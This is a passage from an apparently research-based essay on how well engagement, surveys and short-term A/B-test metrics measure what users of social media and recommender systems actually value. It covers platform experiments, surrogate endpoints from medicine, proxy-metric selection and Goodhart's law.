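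Another approach is to test whether people feel better after leaving a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks.

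People who stayed off Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of emotional state than those who stayed off for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. For comparison, a review cited by Allcott and colleagues found that psychological interventions improve people's emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

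People felt slightly better without these platforms, though they might have felt worse if their time there were as valuable as revealed preference implies. The extra $125 could have contributed to the improvement. The study covered only people who agreed to leave for $25 a week, and they may value the platforms less than other users do. People who left Instagram also spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with its substitutes. Mood is also only part of what people get from a platform, since someone may be glad to have had news of friends or an election without feeling any happier.

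### Changing the feed

Deactivation removes a whole platform, but platforms usually choose between versions of a feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. Moving the other users to the chronological feed had no significant effect on well-being either.

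The extra engagement on X therefore brought no detectable gain or loss in well-being. A small effect is still possible, and general well-being may be too broad a measure to reflect the benefit of a better feed. The experiment also showed that an algorithm can influence the behaviour it learns from. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and users tended to keep following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off. So whom a person follows may partly reflect what the platform has already shown them.

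In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week before the 2024 election. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 participants. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension modified the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in five experimental groups, while a control group kept the normal ranking. Two of the new rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, showed political posts that challenged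 stereotypes about the parties, or favoured political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

Across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. If the platforms had judged these changes by time spent, Facebook and Reddit would have rejected them and X would have adopted them. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had become so infuriating that the new feeds were a respite, but he also quotes Stray as saying "we don't know why we see this particular pattern."

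The new rankings did not clearly make the feeds better for users. Users' reported experiences on social media worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant to read or may have replaced posts that users valued. They found no effect on well-being. On Facebook and Reddit, engagement fell and reported experiences got slightly worse, as revealed preference would predict. The index does not show whether people on X, who spent more time there, enjoyed it more. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones.

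### Why behaviour still counts as evidence

Engagement has an advantage over survey answers because users have to give something up for it. Someone who watches an hour of comedy gives up that hour, but they can tell a researcher they would like more documentaries without giving up anything. Their answer may describe the person they would like to be. People can reasonably disagree about whether to treat it as their true preference, since that favors what people want on reflection over what they choose to watch.

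The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that stated preferences are mostly aspirational. Users asked for fewer tweets from the other political side, which people trying to seem fair-minded would probably not have done. But a feed built on such preferences can also create a problem by showing people less from the other side.

The experiments don't show that engagement is generally harmful either. Most average effects on users' mood and reported experiences were small, and some were indistinguishable from zero. Those averages could hide larger effects on some people. In exploratory analyses, Allcott and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram among women under 25.

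Users may also try to control what an algorithm learns about them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to cover this. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to switch off. Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for 20 songs at a time and calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will keep recommending the singer unless the person refuses more than half of those recommendations. With each refusal, they give up music they would have enjoyed in return for better recommendations later.

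Shirali proved that this strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Other users' engagement keeps steering the algorithm towards the singer. A small extra action, such as clicking a button to show disinterest, can make the algorithm much easier to correct. The click is useful because it states a preference and takes some effort, which makes it credible.

How someone asks people what they want can also affect how informative their answers are. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from participants' descriptions of what they wanted to see. Participants who described their feed in an interview preferred it to a baseline feed by 48% to 29%, and the rest had no preference. For those who used a structured manual process instead, the split was 33% to 28%, which was not a significant difference.

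## Can surveys or combined signals measure value better?

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of value than others. A retweet, for instance, is probably stronger evidence than a click that someone valued a tweet. Platforms usually give each behaviour a weight and add up the results, so somebody has to decide how many clicks a retweet is worth. Researchers have tried to improve on this by inferring the weights from one signal with a clearer meaning, or asking users directly.

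### An anchor for value

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, took the first approach with notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. Their model treated whether a user values a tweet as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. They linked value to behaviour through an anchor, an observable signal whose relationship to value they assumed they knew. They chose the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that users never click it on a tweet they value.

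A simplified calculation shows how an anchor gives meaning to the other signals:

complaint rate = share not valued × complaint rate for tweets not valued

Suppose users complain about 10% of the tweets they don't value and none of the tweets they do. If they complain about 4% of the tweets they click on, then they don't value 40% of those tweets (0.04 ÷ 0.10) and value the other 60%. If they complain about 1% of the tweets they retweet, then they value 90% of those.

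The 10% figure depends on an assumption about how many tweets users value. Milli and colleagues set this share at 50% because they thought the choice mainly rescaled the results. If users complain about 5% of all tweets and value half of them, they complain about 10% of the rest. If they value 80%, they complain about 25% of the rest, and the results become 84% for clicked tweets and 96% for retweeted ones. The order of the signals stays the same, so it is more meaningful than the exact figures.

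They make three assumptions about the anchor:

- Users are more or less likely to complain depending on whether they value the tweet, whatever else they do with it. Otherwise complaints would contain no information about value.
- A complaint does not influence the other behaviours in the model. This is plausible because complaining is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- Once a user has complained, the behaviours that made a complaint more likely, such as a click, give no further information about value. This is automatically true if users never complain about tweets they value.

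### When complaint habits differ

The example also assumes that users complain about unvalued tweets at the same rate regardless of what they did with them. But someone who has clicked on a tweet knows what it contains and may be more willing to complain. If users complain about 20% of the unvalued tweets they click on, the 4% complaint rate for clicked tweets means that they value 80% of them. People who retweet something to mock it may rarely complain. If users complain about only 2% of the unvalued tweets they retweet, the 1% complaint rate for retweets means that they value half of them. A click would then be better evidence of value than a retweet, although the recorded complaint rates haven't changed.

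Milli and colleagues ran into the problem with clicks when they fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users. Their simplest version assumed that a user's behaviours were unrelated to one another once value was taken into account, and it gave mostly negative probabilities, just as a complaint rate of 12% in the example would imply that users value −20% of the tweets. A second version accounted for the fact that users must click on a notification or open it from their phone before they can reply or retweet. But in this version, most behaviours lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet.

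They then noticed that users were more likely to complain after clicking or opening, probably because users needed to see the tweet before judging it. Adding this relationship to the model changed the results considerably. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a tweet, given each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
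| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watches a video in the tweet | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Marks it as a favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweets | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stays on it for over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The final model also accounts for combinations of behaviours. If a user opens a notification from the home screen and then spends a long time in the app, the probability is 0.906. If the user was already in the app when they clicked on the notification, it is only 0.641, since they might have stayed anyway. A fixed weight for time in the app would not capture this difference.

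However, the final model still assumes that once someone has clicked on or opened a tweet they don't value, retweeting or replying to it doesn't affect how likely they are to complain about it. Mocking retweets therefore remain a problem, as do angry replies, which Milli and colleagues give as an example of engagement without value. Someone caught up in an argument may not value the tweet that started it, but may not click "See less often" either.

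The model also requires an estimate of how often users click on tweets they don't value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. If users clicked on 4% of the random notifications and 6% of the algorithm's choices, for example, they would click on 4% of unvalued notifications and 8% of valued ones. But if users valued 20% of the random notifications, those rates would be about 2.7% and 9.3%. The researchers call this method a rough heuristic, since an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

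### How well did they test the anchor?

Milli and colleagues expected value and engagement to differ, so they did not use engagement to evaluate their measure. Instead, they described five kinds of evidence from a 2014 handbook of testing standards. Most resemble the tests that Jacobs and Wallach collected, but one concerns why users behave as they do. Based on that evidence, the researchers rejected favourites as an anchor, because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

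The researchers tested only the relationships among the signals. They expected every behaviour except turning off notifications to raise the probability of value, and a favourite to raise it more than a click. The final model met these expectations, but the researchers had revised the previous version because it did not, so the result is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the model in advance. The link they added did have independent support, since users were more likely to complain after clicking. A stronger test would compare the estimates with users' survey answers, which the researchers suggested but did not do.

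Evidence from other platforms gives some support to the choice of anchor. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with experts from seven major platforms and several research institutions. Participants reported that complaints and other negative controls often correlated highly with survey answers and measures of content quality. In 2022, Facebook found that using predicted dislikes in ranking raised by 3.3% a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time.

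But on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjust their feeds with any control other than following accounts. An anchor based on these controls therefore lets a small group define value for everyone. Some users also report or block posts to make other people less likely to see them.

Whether people use a control can depend heavily on its default setting. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. These figures can't both be the share of people who prefer not to see like counts.

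### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta took the second approach. For their survey measure, "Retentive Relevance", people were asked a single question after a video: how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they separately asked whether a video was worth the user's time, and used Meta's question about interests.

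Before the main survey, the researchers interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the question. Seven could consistently distinguish it from the other two. The interviews helped check the wording, but they cannot show whether the translations worked equally well in other countries.

To test convergent validity, the researchers averaged each user's answers for each type of content and compared the averages across questions. The return question correlated at 0.63 with the question about time and 0.58 with the question about interests. These correlations are substantial, but all three questions used the same five-point format in the same app, so people who give everything high ratings would raise them, like the pupils who gave similar ratings for a teacher's clarity and warmth.

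The correlations varied with the type of content, which was the evidence for discriminant validity. For subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, answers about returning correlated more strongly with answers about time (0.69) than with answers about interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was stronger with interests (0.65) than with time (0.51).

Bakhshi and colleagues also found little overlap between answers to the return question and engagement. Mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, was below 0.15 for every engagement signal, and they concluded that the survey provides new information. But random answers would have no overlap with engagement, so low overlap does not show that the new information is about value. Mutual information of 0.15 isn't necessarily very low either. For two variables that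 follow bell curves, it corresponds to a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the unit.

Researchers at Kuaishou made the opposite argument for their own survey in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. They reported that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with videos they called dissatisfying, and presented this agreement as convergent validity. Strong or weak agreement with engagement could support a survey, but researchers should say beforehand how closely they expect value and engagement to be related. Otherwise they can count either one as success.

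### Is returning a sign of value?

The main test was whether the answers could predict who would watch videos on the platform the next day. The researchers began with a model that used people's activity that day and over the past 28 days, the content and other information, then added the answers to one survey question at a time. The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who returned above a random person who did not.

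| Information used | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answers | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With answers about returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With answers about time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With answers about interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the answers about returning significantly improved the predictions. This is good evidence that those answers contain information about whether people will return, but weaker evidence that they measure value, because returning is itself a form of engagement. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people can keep using a platform they would prefer did not exist. In their policy brief, they point out that a company can increase demand by making life without its product worse.

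The answers may also reflect a person's habits more than the video. Suppose half of users return 90% of the time and answer "likely" after 80% of videos, while the other half return 40% of the time and answer "likely" after 30% of videos. Of those who answer "likely", 76% will return, compared with 51% of the others, even though no answer depends on the video. The 28 days of past activity should remove much of this effect for regular users, but less of it for users with little history, for whom the AUC improved most. To separate the two influences, researchers could ask the same people about several videos and see whether they return more often after the ones they rate highly.

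Bakhshi and colleagues interpret the failure of the other two questions as a sign that they miss something important. Both are about the video a person has just watched, while the return question is about the future. If returning shows that people value the platform, the return question is the better measure of value.

But the same result could mean that returning is a poor test of value. People may accurately report that a video was worth their time and still come back for other reasons, such as habit or fear of missing out. If so, the question about time is not flawed just because it fails to predict returns, and a platform that preferred the return question would be measuring engagement in another way. To choose between these interpretations, researchers need a measure of value other than returning, such as whether people are glad some weeks later about the time they spent on the platform.

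*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes data on whether users return as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. The researchers looked for behaviour that preceded increased activity among people who rarely used a platform. The associations for several shallow forms of engagement switched between positive and negative when the researchers adjusted for how much content people had seen.

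Answers to a survey question can therefore help a platform choose videos that bring people back, even if those answers don't predict whether a particular person will return. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that ranking videos by predicted answers to the interest question improved retention.

### The two-week test

Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a model to predict answers to the return question for any user and video. For 14 days, they used it to reorder recommendations for some users. The system promoted videos when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted them when it was below 0.38, and left the rest alone.

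Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. That is about 300 extra sessions per million, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 560. The rate of likes rose by 0.169%, and the rate of skipped videos fell by 0.188%. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

The drop in complaints is more relevant to value than the tiny rise in sessions, but the survey may not explain the whole drop. The model's inputs included negative feedback, so it could have reduced complaints by demoting the kinds of videos that people already complained about. Comparing it with a model that used the same inputs but no survey answers would show how much the survey added. The researchers acknowledge that a two-week test cannot show whether users benefit in the longer term.

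Longer tests have sometimes reversed early results. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some measures of content quality, such as those for clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender system takes to affect users' experience.

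### Who answers the survey?

All these surveys depend on a small number of volunteers. Kuaishou showed its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires got a click, so a million views would produce fewer than 100 answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* also reports that Kuaishou's question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensured people knew what they were judging, but it left out many videos they had quickly rejected. Meta's questions could appear even after someone had skipped a video.

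Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, tried to correct for survey nonresponse on TikTok. They built a model to estimate each person's chance of answering, and it relied heavily on how many surveys the person had answered before. They then weighted each reply by the inverse of that chance, as developers do for clicks. Under this method, called inverse propensity weighting, a reply from someone with a 2% chance of answering counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

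The weights improved predictions of survey answers, especially for people unlikely to respond. In the quarter of cases least likely to get a reply, the AUC for satisfaction rose from 0.71 to 0.855. But the researchers could only check this against people in that group who did answer, so the result doesn't show that the predictions are right for people who never answer.

In a live test, the share of survey answers that reported sexual content fell by 1.44% without weighting and 3.9% with it. Yu and colleagues treat the larger drop as support for their method, although the weights came from the model they were testing. They acknowledge that some users may answer at random, which this kind of weighting cannot fix.

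### The wording of the question

Small changes in wording can change people's answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants had found significant differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make other people angry. Researchers sometimes ask about others because people may not want to admit something unflattering about themselves. But a question about others measures a different construct, since people can be wrong about how others feel.

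The answer options matter too. Several participants found that people rarely chose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time may not separate adequate videos from excellent ones, because a video can be worth the time without being especially good. YouTube has used a scale with mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies may also choose a question because it gives the answers they want. Several platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. When a question is chosen for that agreement, the agreement is weak evidence that either measure is valid. The alleged matching of teachers' ratings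 in Houston had the same problem.

Asking people what they value in general may give different results from asking them about particular items. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that reranked people's Twitter feeds by values they had selected. The new order had almost no relationship to the original engagement-based order. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, which means the two rankings would put a random pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal, but this result doesn't show which feed was better for users.

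People's general priorities may be a poor guide to what they like in practice. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), adding people's stated priorities to a model did not improve its predictions of how they would rank an AI system's responses.

### From a few answers to every video

Platforms have few survey answers, so they use models to predict how other users would answer about each video. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed bell curves, the model would put two videos in the same order as users' answers only about 56% of the time. That can be useful over billions of recommendations, but it is a weak measure of one person's opinion of one video. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, since random errors in the answers also lower the correlation.

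Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, such as between cats and politics. If the predictions are less accurate for politics, a platform that relies on them will know less about what users want from political content, where the Twitter audit found engagement to be an especially poor guide.

### Satisfaction with the whole platform

Platforms also ask about users' overall satisfaction or well-being, which are closer to value than their opinion of one video. But changes in ranking rarely affect these answers enough to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

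people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect size of 0.05 requires about 6,400 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 requires 160,000. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with its new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

An average effect near zero can hide larger effects on some users, as in the experiments that changed people's feeds. A ranking may also have a larger effect on people who write posts than on people who read them. Still, a company that has to decide within two weeks whether to launch a new ranking can rarely base the decision on users' well-being.

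Narrower questions are often more useful. Meta has regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. In 2020, one of these surveys showed that recent changes to Instagram had made the bullying people reported less severe, but no less common. Software that counts abusive posts can miss such a change, because the harm also depends on who sent the message and what else is happening in the recipient's life.

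## Does a proxy stay valid once decisions depend on it?

A company can rarely wait a year to find out whether a change to its product will still please people. It usually runs an A/B test instead, which randomly gives some users the changed product and the rest the existing one. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts, that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. The outcomes that matter most to the companies take longer to appear, so they judge each change by quick metrics such as clicks and return visits.

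Random assignment can show that a change moved the short-term metric, but not that the long-term outcome will follow. Even if the two have risen and fallen together for years, the change itself may break the link between them.

### When a surrogate can replace the real outcome

Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial that waits for enough deaths to compare two drugs may take many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that responds sooner, such as whether the tumour shrinks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the true outcome is not enough. He proposed that a measure should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. In practice, this requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the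 treatment's whole effect on it:

death rate given surrogate and treatment = death rate given surrogate

If tumour response is a valid proxy for survival, then once we know how a patient's tumour responded, also knowing which drug the patient took should not help us predict the risk of death.

| | Old drug | New drug | New drug, if toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrinks | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Deaths if it shrinks | 20% | 20% | 30% |
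| Deaths if it does not | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Deaths overall | 38% | 32% | 42% |

In the second column, the new drug reduces deaths only by shrinking tumours, so judging the drugs by the surrogate gives the right answer. In the third, the drug shrinks just as many tumours but adds 10 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. Patients whose tumours shrink are still less likely to die than the others, yet more patients die on the new drug than on the old one. Researchers call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

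The surrogate paradox has cost lives. Doctors once used ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, as a surrogate for cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how a drug that reduced arrhythmias was approved before later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of death. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes one trial in which 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack received flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because of high mortality among the treated patients.

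A harmful side effect is only one possible cause of the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that something unmeasured, such as a patient's general frailty, may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. A treatment may also improve the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate is proven to affect the outcome. In the table, for example, shrinking a tumour prevents deaths.

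Prentice emphasized that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which work by a different mechanism. It can also be hard to define a surrogate that meets his condition. He considered judging breast cancer screening by diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that screening doesn't change that risk for women with the diagnosis.

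Researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for the true outcome, but checking Prentice's criteria requires data on that outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Correlation across users and across experiments

Online companies can easily check whether people who click more this month are more likely to subscribe next year. A correlation between the two may only mean that some people have more free time or like the product more. To judge a change by its effect on clicks, a company needs to know whether changes that raise clicks also tend to raise subscriptions.

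The two correlations can even have opposite signs. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more misleading can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

Companies can look for the right correlation in their past experiments, but chance gets in the way. If a test group happens to contain more heavy users than the control group, both the short-term and the long-term metric will look better in that group, even if the change did nothing. The formula for two metrics is:

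covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4 ÷ n) × covariance across users

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and n is the number of users in each experiment, split evenly between the two groups. The last term is the part due to chance.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with simulated data. The true effects on the two metrics have a variance of 0.01 and correlate at 0.2, while the chance errors have a variance of 0.02 and correlate at 0.7. The estimated effects would correlate at (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) ÷ 0.03, or about 0.53. If the true correlation were −0.2, as it might be for clickbait, the estimated effects would still correlate at +0.40. Running more experiments of the same size would not help, but having ten times as many users in each would lower the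 0.53 to 0.28.

Bibaut and colleagues saw the same distortion at Netflix. Across 96 comparisons, the apparent link between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper when they used one million users per experiment than when they used 15 million. They estimated the chance term from the whole user base and subtracted it. This removed about 63% of the bias in the typical case, although they measured the remaining bias against an estimate that applied the same correction to the full experiments.

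### Bing's profitable bug

A search engine's metrics can improve because its results get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a test in which a bug made Bing show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant next to such bad results.

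Microsoft's executives had long-term goals for Bing's share of all searches and for its revenue per search. A larger share of searches could well be a sign of a better search engine, since people can choose another one. But an experiment lasting a few weeks mostly measures how much people search before they give up on Bing. Kohavi and colleagues explained the contradiction by splitting the monthly number of queries into three parts:

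queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has 10 sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.3, the total rises to 23. If the person later loses patience and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 18.4. In an experiment that ended before then, the worse results would look like an improvement.

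Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the key metric, assuming that satisfied people return more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people were completing their tasks, because a fall could also mean that people had given up. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Bing later made its results worse on purpose, users put more effort into their searches and gradually came back less often. That supports the recommendation for a search engine, where people usually want to find an answer and leave, but returning is a less convincing sign of value on social media.

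### How often do quick metrics mislead?

Reversals like Bing's seem to be uncommon. Most participants in the workshop thought short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft's researchers could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

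These findings provide little evidence about whether a metric measures the right thing. They mostly come from comparing a metric with its own later value, so a company could get a perfect match while measuring something users don't value. Agreement between decisions can also be high simply because many changes have no clear effect at either time. And companies usually stop tests early when the results are obviously bad, which leaves less evidence about harmful changes.

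The known reversals tend to involve the quality of what users get. Facebook cut its notifications to only the relevant ones. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. The workshop participants also mentioned games that charge players so aggressively that revenue rises for a while and then falls as players leave. A high overall rate of agreement therefore gives little assurance to a company about to change its measures of content quality.

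### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a way to choose a metric by how well its estimated effects track the true long-term effects:

proxy quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

The signal is how much the metric's true effects vary between experiments, and the noise is the variance of the chance error in one experiment. This is the attenuation formula used earlier for teachers' scores, with noise in only one of the two measures. It implies that the best proxy depends on the experiment's size. In this invented example, return visits are closely related to the long-term outcome but noisy, while clicks are less closely related but easy to measure.

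| Metric | Correlation of true effects | Quality, 1 million users | Quality, 16 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Clicks | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

With 1 million users, the noise is 8 times the signal for return visits and half the signal for clicks, so clicks are the better proxy. With 16 million users, the noise is 16 times lower for both, and return visits are much better.

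The researchers used 307 past tests of a recommender system to combine three metrics, adjusting the weights to the size of each experiment. The combination had a quality of 0.30 on held-out tests, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. One of the metrics, which experts had considered reasonable, had a quality of only 0.03.

A quality of 0.30 is still modest. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the proxy and the true long-term effect will have the same sign in about 60% of experiments. Decisions based only on large, clear effects should do better. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used this approach to compare a new proxy with its existing one on 123 past tests, adopted the new one, and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of writing.

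Such a proxy may fail for a new kind of change, just as blood pressure may fail as a surrogate for a new kind of drug. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. If the company then sends users a notification every seven days, it can raise 7-day engagement without raising 60-day engagement. The correlation was real in the old experiments, but they had not included this way of raising the proxy.

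### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized a simpler version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

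| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses large errors | A team picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The metric and the goal have a different relationship at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for |
| Causal | Someone raises the metric in a way that does not help the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them more |
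| Adversarial | Other people respond to the metric for their own ends | In a story from colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The weekly notifications are a causal failure, but one event can easily involve several variants. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant unavoidable, because every inexact metric contains some error. The extremal variant may be harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how behaviour can change sharply, often with little or no warning, as optimization gets stronger.

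### What a high score is worth

The regressional variant follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a company scores many possible designs:

score = true value + error

The true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a design scores 4, its expected true value is 2, because the true value and the error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. In general, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true values, which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5.

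The company should still choose the design with the highest score, because that design also has the highest expected true value. But the company should expect the true value to be lower than the score, since a score of 6 implies an expected true value of only 3. The score is also worse at telling the best designs apart. It correlates with true value at 0.71 across all designs, but at only about 0.30 among the top 1%.

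The problem can be much worse if the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. As a rough illustration, suppose that for one design in 100, chosen at random, the error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and the company can't tell which designs these are.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, occasional large errors |
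|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The occasional large errors barely matter at a score of 4. But a score of 8 almost always comes from a large error, so a design with that score is hardly better than average. Someone who checked the metric only on ordinary designs would miss this.

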